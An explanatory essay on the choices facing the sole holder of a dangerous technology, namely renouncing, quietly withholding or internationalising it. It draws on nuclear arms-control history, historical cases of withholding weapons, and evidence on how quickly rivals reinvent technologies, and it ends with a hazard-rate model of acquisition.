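# Promising never to rebuild a dangerous technology: secrecy, reinvention and deterrence

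## The choice facing a sole holder

A sole holder is the only person, company or state that has a technology, or knows how to make it, at a given time. The United States was the sole holder of the atomic bomb from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. An inventor who built a single working example, decided it was too dangerous to exist and destroyed it would still be a holder, because they would know how to make another.

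The sole holder of a dangerous technology can renounce it by declaring a commitment not to possess or make it again. Whether that is wise depends on whether the holder's restraint delays anyone else, what the holder gives up, and whether others have good reason to believe the commitment. Much of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where governments faced the choice fairly openly and left records of their reasoning.

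Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to new holders through copying, theft, purchase or reinvention (making it again without the first maker's designs). Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit them. Deterrence in kind means threatening to answer a weapon with the same weapon. Arms control means limiting or abolishing weapons by agreement between rivals, and it usually requires verification, which is how the parties check on one another.

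### Four options

The holder can publicly promise never to make the technology again, and can back the promise by destroying examples, drawings and equipment. A state can also renounce a technology before building it, as American scientific advisers urged for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Other people can see a public promise and respond to it, and breaking it would damage the holder's reputation. But a public promise never to make something again also reveals, to anyone who did not already know, that it can be made.

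The holder can also withhold the technology quietly and keep the ability to build it. Withholding means not building, showing, publishing or releasing something the holder could, and it requires no promise. Some AI developers have done this with finished models. If a rival appears, the holder can resume work. Many states stop short of the bomb in a similar way. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and about two dozen more that retain some capacity to build them as a hedge. But rivals cannot reciprocate restraint they do not know about, and a rival who suspects the holder has the ability may well assume the worst.

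After 1945, the United States in effect kept the atomic bomb for deterrence. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the reasoning in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. American forces were shrinking, officials doubted that they could defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without the bomb, and many expected the monopoly to give them diplomatic leverage. A sole holder faces no rival with the same weapon, so the bomb's purpose was to deter conventional armies. Some people also wanted to use the monopoly to stop anyone else from acquiring the bomb. Several American generals favoured force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. But the public did not want another major war, and many officials were confident that the American lead would last.

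That confidence was misplaced. Lead time, the period in which the first holder remains the only one, turned out to be four years. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Finally, the holder can place the technology under shared or international control. If its rivals agree and the arrangement works, the holder gives up its monopoly without handing the technology to any single rival. The United States proposed this in 1946 and based the design of its proposal on a careful assessment of what it had.

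### What can spread

In 1945 and 1946 much of the American public believed in an "atomic secret", a piece of information that would let the Soviet Union build the bomb if it got out. Zaidi and Dafoe write that scientists worked hard to correct this belief, pointing out that the basic science was already public and that expertise, industry and money mattered too. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the State Department and usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, distinguished theoretical knowledge, practical know-how, plants and raw materials. These spread in very different ways, as does the bare fact that the bomb worked.

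News that someone has built a technology spreads faster than knowledge of how to build it. Rivals who see or hear that it has been built know that it is possible, so their own effort need not be wasted. This knowledge is called an existence proof, and nobody can take it back. After Hiroshima the Soviet Union accelerated its bomb project and Britain restarted its own, which is what one would expect if existence proofs matter. It is hard to say how much they mattered here, because Soviet spies had already reported from inside the American programme, and Hiroshima also gave Stalin a motive by showing him that another power had such a weapon.

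People can pass on a design and the theory behind it in a document or a conversation. The consultants explained that this knowledge would help a rival by ruling out approaches that do not work, settling some features of the weapon in advance, and allowing the rival to run stages of the work side by side. They declined to give a firm estimate, but thought it might save a year or so, or nothing significant. Acheson's committee, in its letter introducing the work of Barnard and colleagues, judged that releasing the smaller set of facts required for the first United Nations talks might take up to a year off a five-year programme. Both groups wanted the talks to go ahead, so they had some reason to play down the danger. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and did not favour disclosure, also signed the committee's letter.

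Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not capture. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists, among American advantages, know-how "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons". The report's consultants expected this advantage to survive the disclosure of theory, because a foreign laboratory that received the papers would still have to gain the experience.

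Materials and equipment are the slowest to move and the easiest to count. For the bomb, the most important material was uranium. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein as saying that no amount of knowledge could produce a bomb without it. How well this kind of control works depends on how scarce the material is, and by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than the planners of 1946 believed.

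### The international control plans of 1946

The consultants, led on technical matters by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, began by asking whether nations could just promise not to make bombs. They concluded that a promise alone would fail, for a reason that also applies to other technologies. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy had many steps in common, so a country that had forsworn the bomb could legally go most of the way towards building one. Its neighbours would have only its word that it would stop, and fear of a surprise attack would give them a reason to start secret work of their own.

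They did not think adding inspectors would make the promise reliable. A single plant of one type might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the technology, and could hardly search for a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. The work would also be too dull to attract the experts it required.

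So the consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than national governments, own the uranium mines and run every activity with a direct military use. Nations would keep the safer applications under licence. The Authority would distribute its plants among several countries. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which everyone would notice, and the other countries would have time to respond and plants of their own to use. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, but the plan did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs.

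Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a harder version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that fear of the bomb would not be enough to prevent its use, because terror had never stopped men from using a weapon. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to insist that punishment for violators be certain and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that his plan began with a survey of Soviet resources but required no matching American disclosure at that point. The United States would give up its bombs last. According to *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable, it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once a system of control and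 punishment was operating. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a stricter condition, under which the United States would give up its stockpile only when the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months, then arrange to check compliance. The veto would stay. On 31 December the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the proposals in the Security Council.

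The two sides disagreed about the order of steps because it determined who would be exposed first. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the United States to disarm without being able to know whether anyone else had. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting could have solved this, because the Soviet Union would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. They think the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own.

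Some of the blame has nevertheless gone to Baruch. Summerscales reports cautious Soviet interest in the earlier plan, and critics at the time, including Acheson, thought the fight over the veto pointless because the other states could go to war over a serious violation whatever the Security Council did. But a gentler proposal would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, dates Stalin's crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but also that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his, so his account hardly suggests that only one side was unwilling.

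### What a promise can change

Without an international authority, a sole holder who wants to renounce the technology has to do so alone. The promise binds only the holder, so its value depends heavily on what everyone else would have done anyway.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival has a 60 per cent chance of making the technology within ten years if the holder makes no promise, and a 50 per cent chance if it does. In ten cases out of a hundred, the promise prevents the spread. In fifty, the rival makes the technology anyway, and the holder has to face that rival without it. In the remaining forty, nobody else would have made it, and the promise removes the only copy in the world, along with the risk that its owner would misuse it or lose it to a thief. A holder who cares mainly about facing an armed rival will refuse to promise, while one who cares mainly about removing the only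 copy may promise even if doing so influences nobody. The promise could also make the rival more likely to succeed, if the rival sees a chance to get ahead and speeds up.

American officials in 1946 thought that restraint on their part would not sway the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy, Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, came away from a private talk with a Soviet diplomat convinced that halting American bomb production would not help persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection. That was one conversation, but it fits what historians have since learned about Stalin's programme.

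Stalin's example does not generalise to every state. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey observed that no country able to make its own atomic weapons had so far chosen not to, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states could have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Far fewer have them today because, according to Robichaud, most states weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. Whether "someone else will build it anyway" therefore depends on who the rivals are, and the claim can be false. But those states decided under alliance guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions, while the existing nuclear powers kept their arsenals, so we can infer little from their restraint about what would happen if a sole holder disarmed alone.

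### Who is promising

An individual inventor can promise to build nothing more and to tell no one, and may die without passing on the tacit knowledge. But the promise binds only the inventor, not a former assistant or a stranger who has the same idea. Outsiders can also hardly check what somebody remembers.

A company can promise more, because it controls its laboratories, its products and, by contract, some of what its employees disclose. But it also changes owners, loses staff to competitors and operates under laws it does not write. The early atomic case offers little guidance for companies, because governments funded and controlled that technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private firms do most of the work on AI.

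Unlike an inventor or a company, a state can forbid the technology to everyone on its territory, sign treaties and admit inspectors. But no higher authority reliably enforces its promises, and a later government may want the weapon back. A state's experts also cannot make the promise on its behalf. Barnard and colleagues worked out in some detail how the United States might surrender its monopoly, but Acheson's committee made clear that only the government, through its constitutional processes, could decide when to stop making bombs.

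## Why holders withhold weapons that others would copy

A country with the strongest forces often has little to gain from a new kind of weapon, because it already expects to win with the weapons it has. It can lose a great deal if the new weapon spreads and lets a weaker rival cheaply cancel its expensive advantage. It may therefore have a selfish reason to withhold even a weapon that works.

This reasoning is persuasive when the holder is already ahead in the kind of fighting the weapon would change, rivals could copy the weapon fairly easily once they saw it work, and the holder has no good defence against it. Withholding must also keep the weapon from rivals. If a rival already has it, the holder gives up the use of the weapon and gets little or nothing in return.

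Since at least the Napoleonic Wars, governments have withheld weapons for fear that others would copy them, but seldom for that reason alone. Cost, moral objections and doubts about whether the weapon worked were usually also reasons to withhold it, and it can be hard to tell which reason decided the matter.

### Fulton's submarine and mines

Robert Fulton, an American inventor, spent several years trying to interest France in a submarine that could attack British warships with explosive charges. In 1803, after France turned him down, a British agent invited him to London. Fulton replied that there must be some mistake, since it was not in Britain's interest to introduce such a vessel. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944), the agent agreed but said that ministers wanted to understand the invention and preferred to have Fulton working for them.

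In 1804 a commission of scientists and engineers rejected Fulton's submarine based on his papers, without meeting him, and recommended testing only the charges. The British government then signed a contract that paid him £200 a month and barred him from telling anyone else about his system for fourteen years. If the government decided not to use the system, but arbitrators found it practicable and better than existing methods, he would receive £40,000 for handing it over. The U.S. Naval Institute article concludes that Britain cared less about using the inventions than about keeping them from France.

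The prime minister, William Pitt, did want to use some of them. Napoleon had 120,000 men on the Channel coast, and ordinary naval attacks had failed to destroy his invasion boats. Pitt told Fulton that, for now, the torpedo would help whoever commanded the seas and be useless to smaller naval powers. Fulton agreed, because British sailors could get close enough to enemy harbours to deliver the charges from rowing boats. He thought the danger would come if somebody introduced submarines, which he expected to take years.

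Lord St Vincent, an admiral who had headed the Admiralty until 1804, thought Pitt was a fool to encourage "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". If it succeeded, he said, it would deprive them of that command. Fulton's figures supported this argument. He priced a mine at £18 and calculated that 6,600 of them would cost about as much as one of the largest warships, so a country too poor to build a fleet could still buy enough mines to threaten one.

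The only source for St Vincent's remark is Fulton's 1810 pamphlet *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, which urged the United States to adopt torpedoes. A British admiral's alarm helped his case, so Fulton had a reason to report it in its strongest form. He also places the conversation after October 1805, when he blew up the brig *Dorothea* in front of British officers. The remark was therefore a comment on a policy already under way and cannot explain why the commission had rejected the submarine the year before.

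Britain had other reasons to drop Fulton. His torpedoes did little damage in raids on Boulogne in 1804. Vice Admiral Sir George Berkeley, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, thought the navy had rejected the scheme more for its "Baseness & Cowardice" than for its failure. The victory at Trafalgar, six days after the *Dorothea* test, left Britain with even less need of new weapons.

Fulton then tried to sell his silence. In December 1805 he asked for £60,000 and an annuity of £2,400 for life, which would stop if he broke the agreement. But in August 1806 he told the arbitrators that no annuity would stop him from giving the invention to his own country if it needed it. They decided against him, and he left for America, which had a small navy and long coasts to defend. In an 1807 letter that Monticello reproduces, President Jefferson called torpedoes very valuable for defending harbours.

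Britain had kept the submarine out of its own navy but had not bought Fulton's restraint. The editor of a 1914 reprint of Fulton's pamphlet remarked that almost a century passed before anyone used the invention extensively. British policy can hardly explain that delay, since Fulton had published his torpedo designs by 1810.

### Cochrane's secret war plans

Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer who later became Earl of Dundonald, proposed two weapons to the Prince Regent for use against French ports. HistoryNet describes them as explosion ships and "sulphur ships", or "stink vessels". The sulphur ships were an early plan for chemical warfare, meant to drive defenders out of their fortifications with poisonous smoke.

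Royal Museums Greenwich holds the proposals, mostly from 1812, with comments by Admiral Lord Keith, Lieutenant General Congreve and others. The Admiralty rejected the plan, in 1811 according to the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, though the dates of the Greenwich papers suggest that discussion continued into 1812.

Cochrane kept the details from the public and went on offering the plan to ministers. In the 1840s a committee of three officers advised against even testing it. They thought Britain could not keep such a weapon to itself, because its first use would show everyone the principle and how to apply it. Here too the fear of copying came with a moral objection, as the officers thought the plan incompatible with civilised warfare.

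During the Crimean War, Cochrane proposed the plan again, for use against the Russians at Sebastopol and in the Baltic. Standing Well Back, a blog on the history of explosive devices, reports that the government consulted the scientist Michael Faraday about the effects of burning 400 tons of sulphur, which suggests that it took the idea seriously. In a spoof letter summarised in SciPer's *A Proposal to Lord Dundonald*, the magazine Punch mocked Cochrane's refusal to reveal his plan and asked whether he would explain it to a commission of scientific men.

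Britain never carried out Cochrane's plan to use sulphur smoke, and the details stayed out of print until the early twentieth century. They stayed secret that long partly because Cochrane and the officials who read his papers were discreet, and partly because nobody used the weapon. Sulphur was common, and an enemy who had watched one attack could have tried the same thing without seeing the plans. But the smoke also depended on the wind, and an officer could have rejected the plan for that reason alone, without considering whether an enemy would copy it.

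### Window and Düppel

In the Second World War, British bombers could confuse German radar by dropping bundles of metal-coated paper strips, which produced clouds of false echoes. The British called this Window. German engineers had developed the same technique, called Düppel, and each side held back from using it for fear that the other would learn it.

The Royal Air Force went for months without using Window, metallised strips that jammed radar, even though it had good reason to think they would work. The government feared that Germany would use the same strips to jam Britain's own radar. Accounts differ on when Window was ready. *Window and the RAF* (The History Man at Large, 2011) puts the first trials in 1941 and a finished system in early 1942, while *Metallised Strips* (Spartacus Educational) dates the convincing tests to early 1943.

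That fear was reasonable. Churchill recalls in *The Hinge of Fate* that by autumn 1942 the Germans had begun fitting receivers that picked up the radar signals of British aircraft hunting at sea, so they could avoid attack. They had learned from a device Britain was using, and paper strips were much easier to copy than a radar set.

Withholding Window left bomber crews more exposed. According to the podcast The History of the Twentieth Century's *399 War in the Air I* (2025), Britain lost more than 2,700 bombers in 1942 to combat and accidents. If Window had prevented a tenth of those losses, a figure invented for illustration, it would have saved about 270 aircraft that year. The real saving is harder to estimate, since Window could not prevent accidents and the Germans would have started adapting to it earlier. The lost crews should be weighed against the damage German bombers could have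 done over Britain with the same strips. That damage had become less likely by 1943, when Germany had far fewer bombers to spare for Britain than in 1940.

The War Cabinet approved Window on 15 July 1943, and the Royal Air Force first used it in the attack on Hamburg on the night of 24 to 25 July. According to History Learning Site, operators at a radar station on Heligoland reported what looked like 11,000 bombers. They knew the Allies did not have that many, but they had great difficulty picking out the real ones.

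Britain's silence about chaff had not protected a monopoly, because Germany already had its own version, Düppel. A government that does not know what its rival has developed may keep withholding a weapon to protect a monopoly it does not have. The silence may still have helped Britain, because a German commander who feared a British reply had his own reason not to use chaff first. But that restraint rested on each side's fear of retaliation rather than on ignorance, and it became less useful to Britain as the British bombing of Germany outgrew the German bombing of Britain.

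### Project Pluto and Burevestnik

In 1957 the United States began Project Pluto to build a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. Such a missile could fly low at about three times the speed of sound, stay up for a day and carry many nuclear bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964) judged that no country was close to having a defence against it. The reactor passed its first full-power test on 22 May 1964, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force cancelled the project on 1 July. The government had spent $260 million on it, according to a fact sheet from NNSS (2023), the former Nevada Test Site.

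Vought's *SLAM*, a history from the company that worked on the missile, reports that the Defense and State Departments ended the project as "too provocative". Fandom's *Project Pluto*, a wiki article, explains that the missile was considered provocative because it would have compelled the Soviet Union to build one too, and nobody knew how to stop it. This reasoning applies St Vincent's argument to nuclear weapons.

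The evidence from 1964 suggests more ordinary reasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the project's last weeks describes a dispute over money and purpose, and does not mention provocation. The armed forces had issued no formal requirement for the missile, and flight tests would have cost another $200 million to $500 million. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought the existing ballistic missiles would be safe from attack far into the future. In June a House committee cut the year's funding to $1 million, which was only enough to put the project in storage.

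As NNSS explains, the missile would also have deafened and irradiated people along its route, possibly including people in allied countries, before it dropped any bombs. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, no one had a satisfactory answer to the danger of a test missile going out of control. Fear that the Soviets would copy the missile may have strengthened the case for cancellation, but there were already strong reasons to cancel it.

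Russia later pursued the same idea, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, now called Burevestnik. According to the official account in TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, work began after the United States announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the treaty limiting missile defences. A country that worries about its ballistic missiles being shot down has more use for a missile that can fly around the defences than the United States had in 1964.

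Russia's top general said the Burevestnik cruise missile flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025, and Putin declared the decisive tests complete. Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026) notes that the defence ministry released no footage of the flight. It also cites American intelligence and Western analysts, who counted at least 13 tests by 2019 and considered only two even partly successful. An explosion during a test in August 2019 killed seven people. American officials blamed Burevestnik, though Russia never identified the weapon.

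In May 2026 Putin said work on the Burevestnik cruise missile was in its final stage. That August, both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests were at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. An analyst told The Insider that this might mean another test was coming (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026).

Sixty-one years passed between Pluto's cancellation and the flight Russia claims, but American restraint probably explains little of that delay. According to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, the Soviet Union also worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and, like the United States, shelved them as too hazardous. The American reactor tests were not secret, so from 1964 anyone who wanted proof that such a reactor could work had it.

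### When the reasoning holds

A holder has reason to withhold such a weapon only if its lead is in the area the weapon would disrupt and is large enough to meet the danger at hand. Britain ruled the seas in 1804 but still could not reach the boats at Boulogne, so Pitt was willing to take a risk that St Vincent thought foolish. They also disagreed about copying, with Pitt considering what France could do with the torpedo that year and St Vincent what weaker navies would eventually do with it.

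Using a weapon usually teaches rivals much more than studying it in secret. The strong party's reasoning is therefore mainly a case against using or displaying a weapon, and the holder can still study it. Britain paid to learn what Fulton knew but declined to build his submarine. Such research can also produce a defence, which leaves the holder with less to fear from copies. The reasoning does not require a public promise never to make the weapon, but American officials made one for biological weapons in 1969, partly because they feared that others would copy the weapons.

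The case for withholding a weapon fails when the rival already has it, or will soon have it whatever the holder does. Britain gave away less than its officials had feared when it used Window over Hamburg, because German engineers already knew how it worked.

A weak sole holder may decide against withholding a weapon even though others would copy it. Fulton wanted his weapons to make all navies useless, which was a reason for a country with few warships to build them.

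## How quickly others reinvent it

Withholding a technology delays its spread only until others can make it themselves. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, whereas Iraq and Libya spent heavily on nuclear programmes and never got a weapon. The delay depends on the technology and on who is trying to make it, and it usually shortens once somebody has shown that the technology works.

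### Why several people invent the same thing

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each worked out calculus in the late seventeenth century. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Britain and Germany each developed radar-jamming strips, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a long list of such cases in an article on whether inventions are inevitable.

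In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), Ogburn explained the pattern by the stock of knowledge that inventors start from. Each invention adds to the stock, and the size of the stock helps determine how often new inventions appear, so the stock grows rather like money at compound interest. If that is right, several people with the same knowledge may well make the same invention at about the same time, and the absence of any one inventor makes little difference. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case in science, and that many discoveries seem to have only one author because others dropped their work when they heard that somebody had finished first.

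Critics object that counts of these "multiples" lump together different things. Two inventors may share credit for a telescope or a steam engine although their designs differed and only one worked well. The second inventor may have heard a rumour about the first. Some pairs are also years apart, which a historian may reasonably call simultaneous, but the sole holder of a technology wants to know how long the gap will be.

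Even a list of perfectly matched cases would not show that inventions are inevitable, because chance alone produces many duplicates. If many people search at random among many possible inventions, and each invention has one finder on average, about 37 per cent of the inventions will have no finder, another 37 per cent will have exactly one, and 26 per cent will have two or more. About four in ten of the inventions that anybody finds will therefore have more than one finder, even though more than a third of the possible inventions remain undiscovered and so never appear on a list.

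The sole holder of a technology can probably learn more about how soon others will reinvent it by looking at what went into it than by consulting lists of past inventions. Others are likely to be close behind if the holder combined published science with ordinary parts, but they may be much further behind if the work relied on a long series of results that the holder never published.

### What an existence proof changes

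Until someone has built a technology, rivals cannot be sure that it is possible. This doubt matters most when the project is expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project would cost a government $100 million and be worth $300 million if it succeeded, and that the government's scientists give it a one in four chance of success. The expected return is $75 million, so the government declines. Then another country demonstrates the technology. The government's own team might still fail, but its chance of success rises to perhaps 60 per cent. The expected return is now $180 million, so the project goes ahead, even if the government has learned nothing about how the technology works.

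Hiroshima removed this doubt for every government at once, but a demonstration only has that effect if people believe it. In 1951 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, announced that his physicist Ronald Richter had produced controlled nuclear fusion. According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), the world snickered, and Perón realised that he had hired someone who was part con man, part madman. An inventor who announces a terrible device, says that they have destroyed it and promises never to make another might meet the same reaction. Such disbelief would embarrass the inventor, but the announcement would encourage rivals less than a public test would.

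An existence proof that comes with some detail can also save a rival from working on methods that lead nowhere. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The report left out the design of the bomb but explained the physics, the organisation of the project and, in general terms, the industrial methods that had produced the nuclear material. A foreign reader could therefore see which methods the Americans had thought worth building factories for.

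Suppose a rival has five plausible methods, only one of which works, and each takes two years to try. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will need three attempts on average, or six years. If a publication lets it rule out three of the methods that fail, the average falls to one and a half attempts, or three years. A rich government can avoid most of the delay by trying all five at once, as the United States did with several ways of enriching uranium during the war, and then the publication mainly saves it money. This may be why *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* expected disclosure of the theory to save a rival so little time.

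### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, began to test what a newcomer could do with only published information. Analysts then called the next state to get the bomb the "Nth country". The laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

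The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, which government reviewers censored heavily. The physicists had to avoid all classified information, although they could use the laboratory's computers for their calculations. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because in person an expert might have raised an eyebrow and revealed that they were on the right track.

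The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, partly because the physicists chose the harder of two known designs, which they found more interesting. They finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years, and staged a hypothetical test in April 1967. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told them that a real test would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson understood this to mean an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

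The physicists compared themselves with the Los Alamos scientists who had designed the first bombs during the war. That group had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world, but did not know whether a bomb was possible. Dobson and his colleagues knew that it was, and they had twenty years of publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Because they had both advantages from the start, the experiment cannot show how much each one helped.

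The result is only a rough guide to how quickly others could produce a design. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American doctoral physicists. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report listed some possible security leaks they had noticed there. But a government in a hurry could have had a design sooner. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who reviewed the experiment, pointed out that it might care less than a scientist about an appealing problem and more about quick results.

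Nobody built the weapon, and designing it cost far less than producing the material would have. A typical estimate for the plants to produce the material was $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. The physicists thought their bomb was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A country that wanted a hydrogen bomb would therefore have had to run a test, which other countries could detect.

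### How long whole programmes took

The first atomic bombs were fission weapons, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, also fuse light atoms and can be far more powerful. Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons, and most had some help.

| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | British and refugee scientists |
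| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | Spies in the American project |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | Experience gained in the American project |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | Little for the first bomb |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | Soviet training and equipment until about 1960 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 (disputed) | A Canadian research reactor |
| Pakistan | 1998 | None | Stolen European centrifuge plans |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2017 (its own claim) | Soviet training, later Pakistani centrifuge technology |

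The Soviet test of 1953 was of a limited design, and a more powerful type followed in 1955. Israel has never acknowledged a test.

Test dates are a poor guide to how long reinvention takes, because countries started at different times. France tested its first fission bomb 15 years after the United States, but it did not spend all of those years trying. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France did, but its first hydrogen bomb a year before France did. Both countries knew that hydrogen bombs worked, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference.

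Hymans avoids part of this problem by counting from the start of each project. He includes only projects to which a country's leaders had clearly committed themselves. All seven countries that began a project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. By 2012, when he was writing, six others had failed and Iran's programme was still going. If technical difficulty were the deciding factor, the later projects should have been faster, since most of the early scientific secrets had come out by then.

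He attributes the difference to management. The early projects mostly took place in countries where officials left technical decisions to scientists, and many of the later ones in countries where a ruler could interfere at will. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the team rushed so much that a costly part cracked in its first trial. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without making any weapons-grade uranium.

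In a second essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans calculates that the countries that failed were considerably richer on average when they started than those that succeeded, so poverty does not explain the failures. China was poor and in turmoil, but it tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its own schedule. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and shielded its scientists from politics.

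There are few cases, and the 17-year average comes from only three countries. Hindsight can also make a failed project look badly managed. But the record shows that a rival who knows a weapon is possible, wants it badly and can pay for it may still take decades or fail. A holder should not assume that every rival will be as quick as the Soviet Union was.

### Gas centrifuges

Uranium enrichment, which increases the share of the kind of uranium a bomb requires, was the hardest part of some early programmes. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning, later made it much easier. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now make the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

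Kemp, who teaches at MIT and used to advise the State Department, also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Citing the study, Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources.

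By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant capable of supplying one bomb a year, according to Kemp, whom Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. Kemp compares this with the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak.

Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites Kemp's estimate that countries working alone on a simple centrifuge took two years on average. Pakistan gave up work on a simple machine of its own to follow plans for a more complicated one, which the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company. That took six years. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan took it. Copying is not always faster than reinvention, because a country that copies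 a design also takes on its problems, without the people who understood them.

American analysts had expected centrifuges to take longer. According to the National Security Archive's summary, a declassified study by Union Carbide, which ran American enrichment plants, estimated about five years for highly industrial countries such as Germany or Sweden, and six and a half for countries such as Israel or Brazil. Non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt would take eight years and need help. These estimates cover the time needed to produce highly enriched uranium, whereas Kemp's two years cover the time needed to complete a centrifuge design, so the difference between them may be smaller than it seems.

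Kemp's conclusion that the technical barrier has gone and Hymans's evidence that bomb projects have become slower can both be right, because a centrifuge is only one part of a weapons programme. Kemp agrees that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions. Libya bought everything in Khan's catalogue, but when it gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Kemp and Hymans also count different countries. Kemp includes Italy and Sweden, which were competent enough to develop centrifuges but did not build bombs. Hymans includes only countries that committed themselves to a bomb, and since 1970 relatively few of those have been well governed.

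The countries best able to reinvent a technology may not be the ones that want it. A sole holder's promise never to rebuild the technology might affect whether a rival wants to build it, but can do little about the rival's ability to do so.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that another party acquires the technology, given that it has not yet done so. If the rate is constant, the probability that the party has acquired the technology by time t is

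P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. To see where this comes from, divide the time t into n short periods. The chance of acquisition in each is about λt/n, so the chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the periods become shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the party has succeeded at some point.

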